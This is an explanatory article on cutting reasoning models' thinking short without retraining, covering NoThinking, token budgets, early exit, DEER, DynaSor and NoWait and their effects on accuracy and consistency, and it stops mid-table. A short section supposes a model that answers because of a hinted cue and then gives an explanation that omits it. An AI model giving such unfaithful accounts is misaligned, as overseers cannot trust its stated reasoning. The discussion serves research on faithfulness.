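# How shortening a model's reasoning without retraining affects its consistency

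## What is the thinking stage, and why shorten it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. This improves results in mathematics, programming and science, but it also makes each answer slower and more expensive, because the model may write thousands of words of reasoning first. Some researchers and companies shorten the reasoning by retraining the model to be brief. Others leave the model unchanged and intervene while it runs, for instance by telling it to skip the reasoning or by stopping it partway. They usually check whether the model still gets as many test questions right, but much less often whether it still behaves the same way in other respects.

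### Tokens and the parts of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are small chunks such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. The model writes one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

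A model generates each token after the one before it, so time and cost grow with the length of the output. Each token also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so earlier tokens can steer later ones, which is why written working is useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer line by line. A reasoning system tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them, and chooses the coffee bean. The justification for "sugar cube" reads smoothly even though the model wrote it after committing to the answer.

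To illustrate the parts of a reasoning model's response, suppose a pack of three pens costs £2 and the model must choose the price of twelve pens from A (£6), B (£8), C (£18) and D (£24).

| Part | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Thinking trace | Packs of three, so twelve pens is four packs. Four times £2 is £8. Wait, is £2 the price of one pen? No, of a pack. So £8, option B. |
| End-of-thought token | A special marker that closes the thinking stage |
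| Explanation | Twelve pens make four packs. At £2 a pack, they cost £8. |
| Final answer | B |

The thinking stage is everything before the marker, and the answering stage is everything after it. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide responses the same way. They also separate the working in the trace from its conclusion ("So £8, option B"), because a model sometimes concludes one thing in its trace and gives another as its final answer.

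The end-of-thought token is an ordinary entry in the model's vocabulary. Normally the model writes it when its own probabilities favour it. But because the model continues whatever text it is given, the person running it can insert the token themselves, and the model will then usually move on to its answer. Several shortening methods depend on this.

They also depend on access to the trace. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen3 can read and edit its thinking trace. OpenAI hides the reasoning text from its customers, though it bills them for those tokens as output. This is one reason research on this subject relies so heavily on open models, which are often small.

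### Overthinking

*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines overthinking as a tendency to produce needlessly long, redundant or complicated reasoning. Its simplest example is a model that works through a full chain of thought to answer "What is 2 + 3?". The survey also describes loops of self-doubt, in which a model keeps rechecking an intermediate result that was already correct. The "Wait" in the pens example is a mild and arguably useful case.

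*DNR Bench*, an early benchmark by Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025), contains 150 prompts that people find easy but that are designed to draw models into pointless reasoning. In one, a recipe uses 60% of 200 mL of milk in the batter and splits the rest equally between frosting and glaze, yet the frosting takes 70 mL. A good reply points out that these quantities contradict each other. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's reasoning) identified the contradiction early but kept reasoning. Across the benchmark, reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as the non-reasoning model GPT-4o, and they often scored worse. The figure of 70 is an extreme, since it comes from early 2025 models and prompts built to trip them up.

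Yang and colleagues built ICBench, a benchmark of inconsistency in reasoning models, and recorded how many tokens each model used on average when its reasoning wasn't shortened. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, used 9,507 tokens, or about 7,000 words, per problem on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers of at most three digits. It used 11,504 on the 2025 competition and 12,406 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. It used only 300 on harmful requests, where it mostly has to recognise the request and decline.

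So almost all of the possible saving comes from the hard mathematics problems. An operator who shortens the thinking stage for every prompt saves almost nothing on harmful requests, but still changes how the model handles them.

Length alone does not prove waste, of course. A hard problem may need 9,000 tokens. To find out how much of the thinking contributes anything, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut traces at successive points and made the model answer 16 times from each cut. They did this for six open models on mathematics, science and programming questions, where an unrestrained trace averaged 8,281 tokens. For a trace of n steps, let L(k) be the number of tokens in the first k steps and P(k) the share of correct answers when the model stops there. Let k\* be the earliest cut at which P reaches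 its highest value. Guan and colleagues then define two quantities:

- overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k\*) / L(n), the share of thinking tokens that come after the peak
- accuracy degradation = P(k\*) − P(n), the accuracy lost between the peak and the end of the trace

The first averaged 64.3%, so nearly two-thirds of the thinking came after the point where stopping would have given at least as good a result. The second averaged 9.03 percentage points.

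The 64.3% is hard to turn into an actual saving because finding k\* requires the answer key. It also varies, with two traces from the same model on the same question differing in their overthinking ratio by 20 points on average. The 9.03-point loss calls for more caution because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true value. Some of the loss may therefore be an artefact of picking the best cut in hindsight, and the benchmark results give some support for this. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, 78.8% of tokens came after the peak, but accuracy then fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where a lucky run of guesses can look like an early peak, accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

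Luck is probably not the full explanation, however. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, where the model reaches the right answer and keeps it through the superfluous text that follows, from harmful overthinking, where it reaches the right answer and then loses it. In tests mostly on models that reason about images, they found the harmful kind in 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. Lucky guesses should have made it more common in multiple-choice questions, where having only a few options makes guessing easier. They also found that stopping the reasoning early reduced the verbose kind by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind. This evidence supports shortening mainly as a way to save computation, and gives less reason to expect that it will also recover lost answers.

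### Retraining a model or cutting it short

Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, divide methods for shortening reasoning into two families. Training-based methods fine-tune the model on short worked solutions, or use reinforcement learning to reward answers that are both correct and brief. Training-free methods give instructions in the prompt, change how the software picks tokens, or set rules for when to stop. Zhu and Li also count model merging as training-free, although it creates a new model by blending the weights (the numbers set during training) of two others. In the strict sense, training-free shortening acts only at inference, when the model is in use, and leaves the weights unchanged.

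Training-free methods are attractive because anyone who can run an open model can apply them within minutes, but their savings are less certain. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares the approaches on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance of accuracy and length, followed by training-free methods and then fine-tuning. The training-free methods kept accuracy well but did not shorten the reasoning much on harder datasets, where models use the most tokens. Newer methods may do better. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, use a small model to steer a large one towards shorter reasoning at every token, and report that Qwen3-32B's reasoning became 31% shorter across seven benchmarks with no change in accuracy.

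Whether shortening involves retraining also matters for studying how it affects behaviour. If a retrained model starts to follow bad hints, the cause may be the shorter reasoning or something else it learned during training. Training-free shortening leaves the weights unchanged, so the experimenter can attribute a change in behaviour to the intervention itself.

Commercial providers now let customers adjust how much a model thinks. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a response may use anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Customers can choose an effort level, but not always zero, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests that set the effort to "none". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar scale for Claude, which also adjusts its thinking to each request. Turning the effort down requires no retraining, but the developer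 has presumably already trained the model to respond to the setting, so this is only partly a case of shortening reasoning without retraining. Anthropic warns that less thinking may lower quality, and advises customers who steer thinking through prompts to compare how often the model thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good the answers are.

### Accuracy, consistency and faithfulness

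That advice is sensible and matches how researchers test their own methods. Zhu and Li name accuracy and token count as the field's two primary measures. A method can do well on both and still change how the model behaves when the prompt changes. Distinguishing three properties helps explain how.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer is correct.

Consistency is the degree to which the final answer stays the same when the prompt changes in a way that should make no difference. The change may be a new framing, which is the setting or format of the question, such as asking the pens question without its four options. It may also be a cue, which is a hint or suggestion added to the prompt, such as a remark that a clever classmate chose D.

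A response is faithful if the reasoning the model presents is what actually led to its answer. Suppose the model picks D because of the classmate, but explains its choice by saying that twelve pens at £2 each cost £24. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the classmate's influence.

None of these guarantees the others. A model that always takes £2 to be the price of a single pen will answer £24 under every framing and cue, so it is perfectly consistent but always wrong. Its explanation may also be faithful, if it did reach that answer by multiplying twelve by two.

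A model's accuracy can stay the same even when its answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two framings and gets 80 right in each. If it misses the same 20 questions both times and gives the same wrong answers, nothing has changed, but if it misses 20 entirely different questions the second time, 40 of its answers have changed. A benchmark that uses only one framing cannot distinguish these two cases.

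Yang and colleagues asked whether shorter reasoning is a "free lunch". They worry that a model under pressure to be brief will skip steps that kept its answer steady, or will still respond to a hint but no longer write down that it did so. However, Yue and colleagues note that extra thinking can make a model's output more variable. A model that reaches correct answers and then abandons them might well become steadier if it stopped sooner. Both effects could occur in the same model on different questions, and an average accuracy score would hide them.

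## How do training-free methods cut the thinking short?

Training-free methods change either the text the model continues or the odds of its next token. The table below shows four of them on the twelve pens problem, with made-up responses. Bold text comes from outside the model, and "(end)" stands for the end-of-thought token.

| Method | Thinking stage | Answering stage |
|---|---|---|
| NoThinking | **Okay, I think I have finished thinking. (end)** | Twelve pens make four packs. At £2 a pack, they cost £8. B |
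| Prompted budget ("use less than 30 tokens" in the question) | Four packs at £2 each is £8. (end) | £8, so B |
| Hard budget of about 15 tokens | Packs of three, so twelve pens is four packs. Four times **(end)** | **Final Answer:** B |
| Early exit at the word "Wait" | Packs of three, so twelve pens is four packs. Four times £2 is £8. **(end)** | Twelve pens make four packs. At £2 a pack, they cost £8. B |

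A fifth method, NoWait, inserts nothing and instead stops the model from writing certain words.

### NoThinking

Normally the operator sends a question and the model opens its own thinking stage. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced NoThinking, a method in which the operator writes the first lines of the model's response. These lines open the thinking stage, give the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and close the stage. The model then most likely continues with a solution, because the text so far looks like a response whose thinking is complete.

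Ma and colleagues call this prompting, but the dummy text goes into the model's response, not the user's message. If a user typed the same text into a chat window, it would become part of the question, and the model would still start its own thinking stage. NoThinking therefore needs software that lets the operator write the start of the response. Ma and colleagues did not test closed models because they lacked this access.

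NoThinking removes the thinking stage, but the model still does some reasoning as it writes out a solution, as in the first row of the table. On the benchmarks Ma and colleagues used, NoThinking responses contained between a fifth and a half as many tokens as full responses.

One variant leaves the dummy stage empty. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this variant as a baseline, but takes a vote among eight responses to each question. Voting makes answers steadier whether or not the model thinks first, so its results are weak evidence of how steady a single NoThinking response would be. ICBench, the inconsistency benchmark, keeps the original dummy sentence.

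### The prompted budget

The mildest intervention is to ask for shorter reasoning in the prompt. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested 31 prompts on the length and style of a chain of thought. One was "Use at most k tokens", with k from 1 to 500, and others told the model to use only numbers or to ignore grammar. The model still starts, writes and ends its reasoning as it normally would, and nothing enforces the limit. Lee and colleagues found that models did not always keep to it, but the instructions changed the length a great deal.

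They ran these tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3, which have no separate thinking stage. Reasoning models may be less responsive. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, a token budget, but its responses to AIME 2024 problems became only 3% shorter.

This is difficult partly because a model has no built-in counter. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples and tried several ways of telling it how long to think. When they stated a maximum number of tokens, the average length of its reasoning stayed within the limit in two of five evaluation runs, and they concluded that it could not reliably count tokens even when trained to. When they stated a maximum number of steps instead,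 the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. A general instruction to think for a short or a long time worked better.

ICBench adds a cap on output length to the prompted budget. Yang and colleagues first ran each model on each task without restriction and calculated the average length of its responses. They then told the model to use fewer tokens than this average, and set the software to cap the whole output at that average. Qwen3-8B therefore had over thirty times as many tokens for an AIME 2024 problem as for a harmful request. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-14B had a budget of 375 tokens for a request to write a hacking script. It refused with and without the budget, but the refusal shrank from 611 tokens to 291.

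ICBench's prompted budget combines two interventions, an instruction and a cap. Unless all of a model's responses are equally long, some are longer than its average, and these must either become shorter or lose their endings. The cap covers thinking and answering together, and Yang and colleagues don't describe any step that ends the thinking stage when the tokens run out. A response that reached the cap while the model was still thinking would have no final answer, and a comparison of answers might then count the missing answer as a changed one.

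### The hard budget

A hard budget forces the model to answer once its thinking reaches a set limit. In the version Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing, software counts the thinking tokens as the model writes them. At the limit, the software appends the end-of-thought token and the words "Final Answer:", and the model gives the best answer it has. Because the software does the counting, all five evaluation runs stayed within the limit.

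The software cuts the reasoning off regardless of what the model is writing. In the pens example, the cut falls halfway through a multiplication. The model has worked out that there are four packs, but it must now calculate the product and match it to an option without writing down either step.

The same technique can lengthen the reasoning. To enforce a minimum, the software blocks the end-of-thought token when the model is about to write it and adds "Wait" to the trace. Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate this with a model that counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and is ready to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question and finds three.

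Implementations differ in what they limit and what they append. Ma and colleagues limit the whole response, not just the thinking stage. If the model is still thinking at the limit, they insert the end-of-thought token and "Final Answer:". Under NoThinking, the thinking stage is already closed, so they insert only "Final Answer:". For programming tasks, they replace "Final Answer:" with the marker that opens a code block. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also tests ten stopping methods, uses twelve thinking budgets between 512 and 32,768 tokens and allows up to 2,048 more for the answer.

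The text inserted to end the reasoning affects what a researcher can learn from the response. If it includes "Final Answer:", the model will likely give only an answer, with no explanation to check for faithfulness. If it is just an end-of-thought token, the model can explain its answer, but it can also keep reasoning.

### Early exit

A fixed budget sets the same limit for "What is 2 + 3?" and an olympiad problem. Early exit aims to stop each trace once it contains enough reasoning for its problem. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, by Yang, Si and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind ICBench), supports this approach with a test that cut traces at fixed fractions of their length. The cut that corrected the most wrong answers came 40% of the way through on a mathematics benchmark and 50% on a science one, and it also varied between individual problems.

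Nguyen and colleagues describe early-exit methods with one general algorithm. Let x be the prompt and r(t) the trace after t tokens. The algorithm repeats these steps as the model writes.

1. A checkpoint function looks at x and r(t) and returns 1 if this is a place to consider stopping. If it returns 0, the model writes the next token.
2. At a checkpoint, a verifier computes u(t), an estimate of whether the trace so far is sufficient for an answer.
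3. A stopping rule turns u(t) into a decision, for instance by comparing it with a threshold.
4. If the decision is to stop, the software appends the intervention, usually the end-of-thought token, and the model generates its answer from x, r(t) and the intervention. Otherwise the model continues thinking.

If the rule never fires, the model finishes its trace normally. A hard budget is the same method with a single checkpoint at the limit and a rule that always stops. NoThinking is the extreme case, an exit at t = 0. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) treats the choice between thinking and not thinking as a harder form of early exit. One difficulty is that the verifier has no trace to examine.

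The methods differ mostly in their verifiers. Some verifiers read the model's internal activations, often through a small classifier. The reasoning model's weights stay the same, but someone has to train the classifier, so Nguyen and colleagues count such methods as training-based. Other verifiers measure how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, or insert a question about whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. Still others prompt the model for a trial answer and then discard it.

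Early exit is also useful for studying consistency because it leaves the trace unchanged up to the stopping point. Nguyen and colleagues therefore record one full trace for each question and replay it to all ten methods, each of which picks its own stopping point. If two answers differ, the cause is either the stopping point or the randomness in writing the answer, because both answers come from the same trace. A prompted budget doesn't allow this comparison, since it can change the trace from the first word.

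### DEER: confidence in a trial answer

DEER, a method from Yang, Si and colleagues, places its checkpoints at words that mark a change of direction, mainly "Wait". In the pens example, the model writes "Four times £2 is £8." and then "Wait". The software replaces "Wait" with a phrase that announces a final answer, and the model fills in a trial answer, such as "£8".

The verifier then computes the model's confidence. For each token of the trial answer it takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token in its vocabulary, and it averages these values over the n tokens of the answer:

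C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If "£" has a probability of 0.99 and "8" has a probability of 0.95, the confidence C is 0.97. The software then deletes the trial answer. If C is above a threshold λ, the software appends the end-of-thought token, and the model writes its explanation and final answer. Otherwise, the software puts "Wait" back, and the model continues reasoning about whether £2 was the price of one pen.

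Researchers use different values for the threshold, λ. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) sets it at 0.95, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* sets it at 0.9. With a confidence of 0.97, DEER would stop at either threshold. But if the model had given "8" a probability of only 0.85, the confidence would be 0.92, and DEER would stop only at the 0.9 threshold.

C measures how predictable the answer is given the trace, not how likely it is to be correct. A model that misread £2 as the price of a single pen could arrive at £24 with equal confidence. When DEER stops at "Wait", it cuts off the check that would catch this mistake, just as an extra "Wait" led to the right count in "raspberry". Yang, Si and colleagues respond that confidence tends to be clearly lower when the reasoning is incomplete or flawed. That may be true on average and still not protect against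 a misreading at the start.

Averaging over tokens causes another problem when the answer is long. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the first 20 tokens of a program are often just imports and a function name, which are easy to predict whether or not the model has solved the task. They let trial answers to programming questions run to 100 tokens so the confidence score would reflect some of the solution.

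### DynaSor: agreement between trial answers

DynaSor, from the research group Hao AI Lab, probes the model for an answer every 32, 64 or 128 tokens. It adds "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to the trace, followed by the opening of a final answer. It stores the model's reply and removes the probe, so the reasoning continues unaffected. If the reply contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm", DynaSor discards the reply because such words suggest doubt. When enough replies in a row give the same answer, it ends the thinking stage.

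The pens trace is too short for these intervals, so this example uses a probe every ten tokens. The first probe returns £24 because it comes before the model has worked out the number of packs. The next three all return £8. If the rule requires three matching answers, DynaSor stops after the fourth probe, at about 40 tokens. By then the model has checked whether £2 was the price of one pen or of a pack, a check that DEER would have skipped.

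Three matching answers from consecutive probes are weaker evidence than three independent solutions would be, because the probes share nearly all of their text and an early misreading would affect all of them. The rule also requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers or option letters. Nguyen and colleagues left DynaSor out of their main comparison on programming tasks because it would have had to write a complete program at every probe.

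Hao AI Lab tried different numbers of matching answers. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* requires three matching answers and allows at most 20 probes per problem, after which the model continues without probes until it finishes or reaches an overall limit. With a probe every 128 tokens, the twentieth would come after 2,560 tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through Qwen3-8B's average response on AIME 2024. If its answers hadn't met the matching requirement by then, the model would not stop early. Two papers can therefore both report results for "DynaSor" even if their settings would stop the same trace thousands of tokens apart.

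### NoWait

The word "Wait" makes an s1 model think for longer, and DEER uses it as a point where the reasoning can stop. NoWait prevents the model from writing "Wait" and other words that usually introduce second thoughts. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a reasoning model needs to write such words when it reconsiders a step.

Wang and colleagues first ran QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, 32 times on AIME 2025 and collected 17 frequent words from its traces, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "again". For each model they then searched the vocabulary for every token that contains one of these words, to catch variants such as "WAIT". The search also found "Ohio", which contains "oh", and would find "know" and "distribution", which contain "now" and "but", so they removed unreasonable matches by hand.

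While the model writes, the software gives every banned token a very low score before converting the scores to probabilities, so the model almost always picks another token. If "Wait" is banned, then after "Four times £2 is £8." the model might write "So the answer is B", or it might write "Is £2 the price of one pen?" and do the same check without writing "Wait" first. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still checks its work with all the reflection words blocked, finding an invalid root of an equation and rejecting it.

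NoWait lets the model write its own end-of-thought token, so only the software's usual limit caps the length, and the saving is fairly modest, at 13% to 31% on the written mathematics benchmarks. It also changes the trace from the first blocked word onwards, which is why Nguyen and colleagues leave it out of their comparison of early-exit methods. Banning "but" and "however" discourages rechecking, but a model also needs such words to set one consideration against another. That could matter more for a request that calls for judgement than for an equation.

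### Effort levels in commercial models

Customers of commercial models usually choose a setting, such as an OpenAI or Anthropic effort level, instead of changing the trace itself, for example by placing an end-of-thought token. Of the methods above, the prompted budget is the easiest to use with these models because it requires only a sentence in the prompt.

Providers do not publish exactly how they train their models to respond to these settings, but open research shows one way it can be done. L1, a method that *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* uses for comparison, adds "Think for N tokens." to each training question, with N drawn at random between 100 and 2,048. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model partly according to length. The instruction looks the same as a prompted budget, but the model has been trained to associate it with traces of a certain length.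 An effort level presumably relies on a similar association, though it is less precise than a token count.

A trained effort level therefore acts before the model writes anything. The model can use a quicker method or skip an optional check, and it still ends the thinking stage itself. An injected token arrives partway through a trace that the model began without any such limit. In the pens example, a model at low effort might write "Four packs, £8" and end the stage there, while a hard budget stops the longer version at "Four times". Nguyen and colleagues warn that an end-of-thought token in an unusual place may not end the reasoning cleanly.

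Wang and colleagues applied NoThinking to three models on AIME 2024, and their results suggest that it shortens output more when a model has been trained to answer without thinking. Qwen3-32B, whose developers had trained it to answer both with and without thinking, dropped from 12,720 tokens to 2,511. The other two models had no such training and often continued to reason at length. QwQ-32B dropped from 14,142 tokens to 7,980, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 15,161 to 6,200. Qwen3-32B came closest to answering without further reasoning, and its accuracy also fell furthest.

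The comparison is imperfect because these are three different models and Wang and colleagues formatted the prompts differently for Qwen3. Still, it shows that the same inserted text can act as a switch that one model recognizes but have only a weak influence on another. Findings about injected tokens may therefore not apply to effort levels. A developer could have trained a model to behave well at low effort, or the training could have introduced faults that cutting a reasoning trace short would never reveal.

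Testing both effort settings and external cuts on one model would help separate their effects. This is possible with open models that have effort settings. Nguyen and colleagues did part of it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they ran at high effort before cutting its traces from outside. Repeating the cuts at low effort would show whether traces the model has already kept short are more or less sensitive to where they are cut.

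## How much accuracy is lost, and how much time is saved?

The 2025 study that introduced NoThinking argued that a reasoning model can often do without its thinking stage. In later tests on more models, skipping that stage caused much larger losses in accuracy. Stopping it partway kept most of the accuracy on mathematics and science, but did so much less reliably on other tasks. The time saved is harder to determine, because a method can save tokens without saving time.

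### The 2025 case for skipping

Ma and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used seven benchmarks of competition mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving, and scored the model by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a question is correct. If c of n responses are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct response out of four, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Higher values of k are more generous, since a user with 16 different answers still has to find the correct one.

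With no limit on length, NoThinking matched full thinking on the two theorem-proving benchmarks while writing 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five benchmarks, a single NoThinking response was correct less often, and NoThinking caught up only as more responses were sampled per problem.

Ma and colleagues then gave both modes the same strict token limit. On AMC 2023, an American mathematics competition that is easier than AIME, NoThinking scored 51.3% with about 700 tokens, while thinking scored 28.9%. A model that normally thinks for thousands of tokens has barely started at 700, so the software cuts it off and makes it guess, whereas under NoThinking it spends all its tokens on a solution. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking again scored higher for single responses. The comparison therefore supports skipping thinking over cutting it off very early, but it doesn't show that thinking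 is useless when the model can finish. On programming problems, thinking scored higher even with low limits, probably because closing the thinking stage hardly shortened those responses.

The study also contains some early evidence on consistency. For each question, Ma and colleagues calculated the entropy of the answers, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of responses that gave answer i. H is zero if all responses agree and rises as the answers spread out. Neither mode was more consistent overall, but raising the token budget reduced entropy more under thinking than under NoThinking. On AMC 2023, raising it from 700 to 1,700 tokens cut average entropy from 1.98 to 1.36 under thinking, but only from 1.45 to 1.34 under NoThinking. The other two mathematics comparisons show the same pattern. Some of this drop reflects rising accuracy, since correct answers to a question all agree.

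The study's most practical proposal was to generate several NoThinking responses at once and choose among them. For theorem proving, the proof checker Lean can identify the valid responses. Using Lean, NoThinking matched full thinking at one-seventh of the latency and with a quarter of the tokens. Mathematics problems with a numerical answer have no such checker, so Ma and colleagues ranked the responses by the model's confidence and held a weighted vote. On OlympiadBench, the vote scored 55.79% at one-ninth of the latency of a single response with full thinking, which scored 54.1%.

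NoThinking's accuracy depends heavily on how the final answer is chosen from the parallel responses. On AIME 2024, it scored 50% with the weighted vote but only 20% when Ma and colleagues took the single most confident response. The competition has only 30 questions, so this is a drop from 15 correct answers to 6, but it is still large. "Latency" in these results means the number of tokens in the longest parallel response, not the time in seconds.

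### How the loss varies with the question and the model

A fairer test of skipping thinking allows enough tokens for the thinking to finish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *AdaptThink* before training a model to choose when to think. They allowed a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model about 16,000 tokens and compared its normal responses with responses that began with an empty thinking stage.

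| Benchmark | Full thinking | Empty thinking stage |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 87.9%, 682 tokens | 85.1%, 283 tokens |
| MATH500 | 90.2%, 3,674 tokens | 80.6%, 697 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5%, 10,306 tokens | 24.2%, 1,929 tokens |

Skipping thinking saved more tokens on harder problems but also reduced accuracy more. The same trend held across MATH500's five difficulty levels. Skipping made little difference on levels 1 to 3 and was slightly better on level 1. But the loss of accuracy depends on more than mathematical difficulty. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 51.2% without thinking, even though the model normally used just 1,257 tokens per question.

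These losses also imply a minimum level of inconsistency. If accuracy on AIME falls from 53.5% to 24.2%, at least 29 in every 100 answers have changed from right to wrong. The total number of changed answers may be much higher, because others may have changed from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

The loss in accuracy depends as much on the model as on the questions. Guan and colleagues cut traces at successive points, the earliest of which left no thinking. Averaged over their six models and four groups of benchmarks, accuracy fell from 71.78% with full thinking to 36.25% with none. The three distilled DeepSeek models lost between 17 and 27 percentage points, while gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen3 models lost between 38 and 54. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, the most accurate model with full thinking, lost the most, and its score on AIME problems dropped from 85.28% to 1.78%.

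The model in the NoThinking study was one of the three distilled ones, so the 2025 results probably made skipping thinking look safer than it is for other models. One possible explanation for the difference is that the distilled models still work through the problem when they write out a solution, whereas the Qwen3 models in this test were trained only to respond with thinking. Another is that Guan and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens and marked an answer wrong if they could not extract a result from it, so a model that kept reasoning in its answer could have reached the limit before giving a result.

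### Token complexity

Lee and colleagues proposed that each question needs a certain amount of written reasoning, which could explain why skipping is harmless on one question and badly hurts accuracy on another. They tested 31 prompts for shorter chains of thought and found that response length predicted accuracy well, while writing in bullet points, in Chinese or without spaces made little difference. On one MATH-500 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly with nearly every prompt that made it write more than about 53 tokens, and its shorter responses were wrong.

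They call this threshold the token complexity of the question. Let τᵢ be the token complexity of question i for a given model, and t the length of the response. They hypothesize that the model answers correctly if t ≥ τᵢ and incorrectly otherwise. If no length is enough for a correct answer, τᵢ is infinite.

The hypothesis gives a lower bound on how short responses can be on average. Suppose a test has four questions with token complexities of 20, 100, 300 and infinity. The best possible accuracy is 75%, and the cheapest way to reach it is to write exactly 20, 100 and 300 tokens on the first three questions and nothing on the last, an average of 105. In general, the bound is

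T\* = (1/n) × (sum of τᵢ over the questions the model can solve)

With a smaller budget, the best policy is to solve the questions that need the fewest tokens first. A budget averaging 30 tokens per question across the whole set would be enough to solve the questions that need 20 and 100 tokens, and accuracy would be 50%.

The measured responses were much longer than the bound. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, GPT-4o wrote 586 tokens when told to think step by step and 415 when told to be concise. The bound was 121 tokens. Across five models and three datasets, the instruction "Be concise" shortened responses by a factor of 1.16 to 1.47, while responses at the bound would have been shorter by a factor of 2.6 to 11.2.

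No real method could reach the bound, because it would have to know in advance how many tokens each question needs and write exactly that many. Asking the model to guess how many tokens it needed, then holding it to that guess, did slightly worse than telling it not to use proper grammar. Requesting a bare answer first, and a chain of thought only if that answer was wrong, came close to the bound, but this requires a way to tell whether an answer is wrong.

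The threshold model is a useful simplification, but its reported accuracy overstates how well it fits. Lee and colleagues chose each question's threshold to match the results for that question, and these thresholds then predicted whether a response was right with about 90% to 97% accuracy. But if a language model gets a question right under 29 of the 31 prompts, a threshold of zero is already correct 94% of the time. The threshold model also implies that extra reasoning never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which conflicts with the harmful overthinking that Caldarella and colleagues found. The evidence is also limited to mathematics questions and older language models with no separate thinking stage.

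### An audit of ten early-exit methods

Early-exit methods try to find the threshold while the model is thinking. Nguyen and colleagues published the most thorough test of early exit in November 2026, covering ten methods, five open models and eight benchmarks. Most of the methods, including DEER and DynaSor, are training-free. The benchmarks cover three domains: mathematics and science, programming, and factuality. The factuality benchmarks are TruthfulQA, which contains questions about popular misconceptions, and HaluEval, which requires yes-or-no judgements about made-up content.

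All ten methods replay the same recorded trace, so none benefits from getting a luckier trace than the others. At each checkpoint, the software generates one trial answer and gives each method only as much of it as the method would normally request.

The total token count for a response includes the reasoning up to the stopping point, the final answer, any questions about whether to stop, and any trial answers. The last two matter because a method that constantly checks whether to stop can end the reasoning early and still generate more tokens than it saves.

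Nguyen and colleagues compare the methods with an oracle, an ideal rule that looks at the answer key. They force an answer at each of their twelve thinking budgets, and the oracle takes the smallest budget that yields a correct one. Their efficiency score, target-integrated token efficiency (TITE), measures how close a method comes to this ideal:

1. Set 1,000 evenly spaced accuracy targets, from just above the accuracy without thinking up to the oracle's accuracy.
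2. For each target, find the smallest cost c at which the method's correct answers costing no more than c tokens are enough to reach the target.
3. Divide the oracle's c by the method's c, and cap the result at 1. If the method never reaches the target, score 0.
4. Average the scores over all targets.

Suppose accuracy is 40% without thinking and 90% for the oracle, so the middle target is 65%. If the oracle reaches 65% with answers of up to 1,000 tokens each and a method needs answers of up to 4,000, the method scores 0.25 for that target. If the method's overall accuracy is 80%, it scores 0 for any target above 80%.

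The table gives accuracy for two of the five models, along with DEER's efficiency score.

| Model and domain | Full thinking | No thinking | DEER | Oracle | TITE of DEER |
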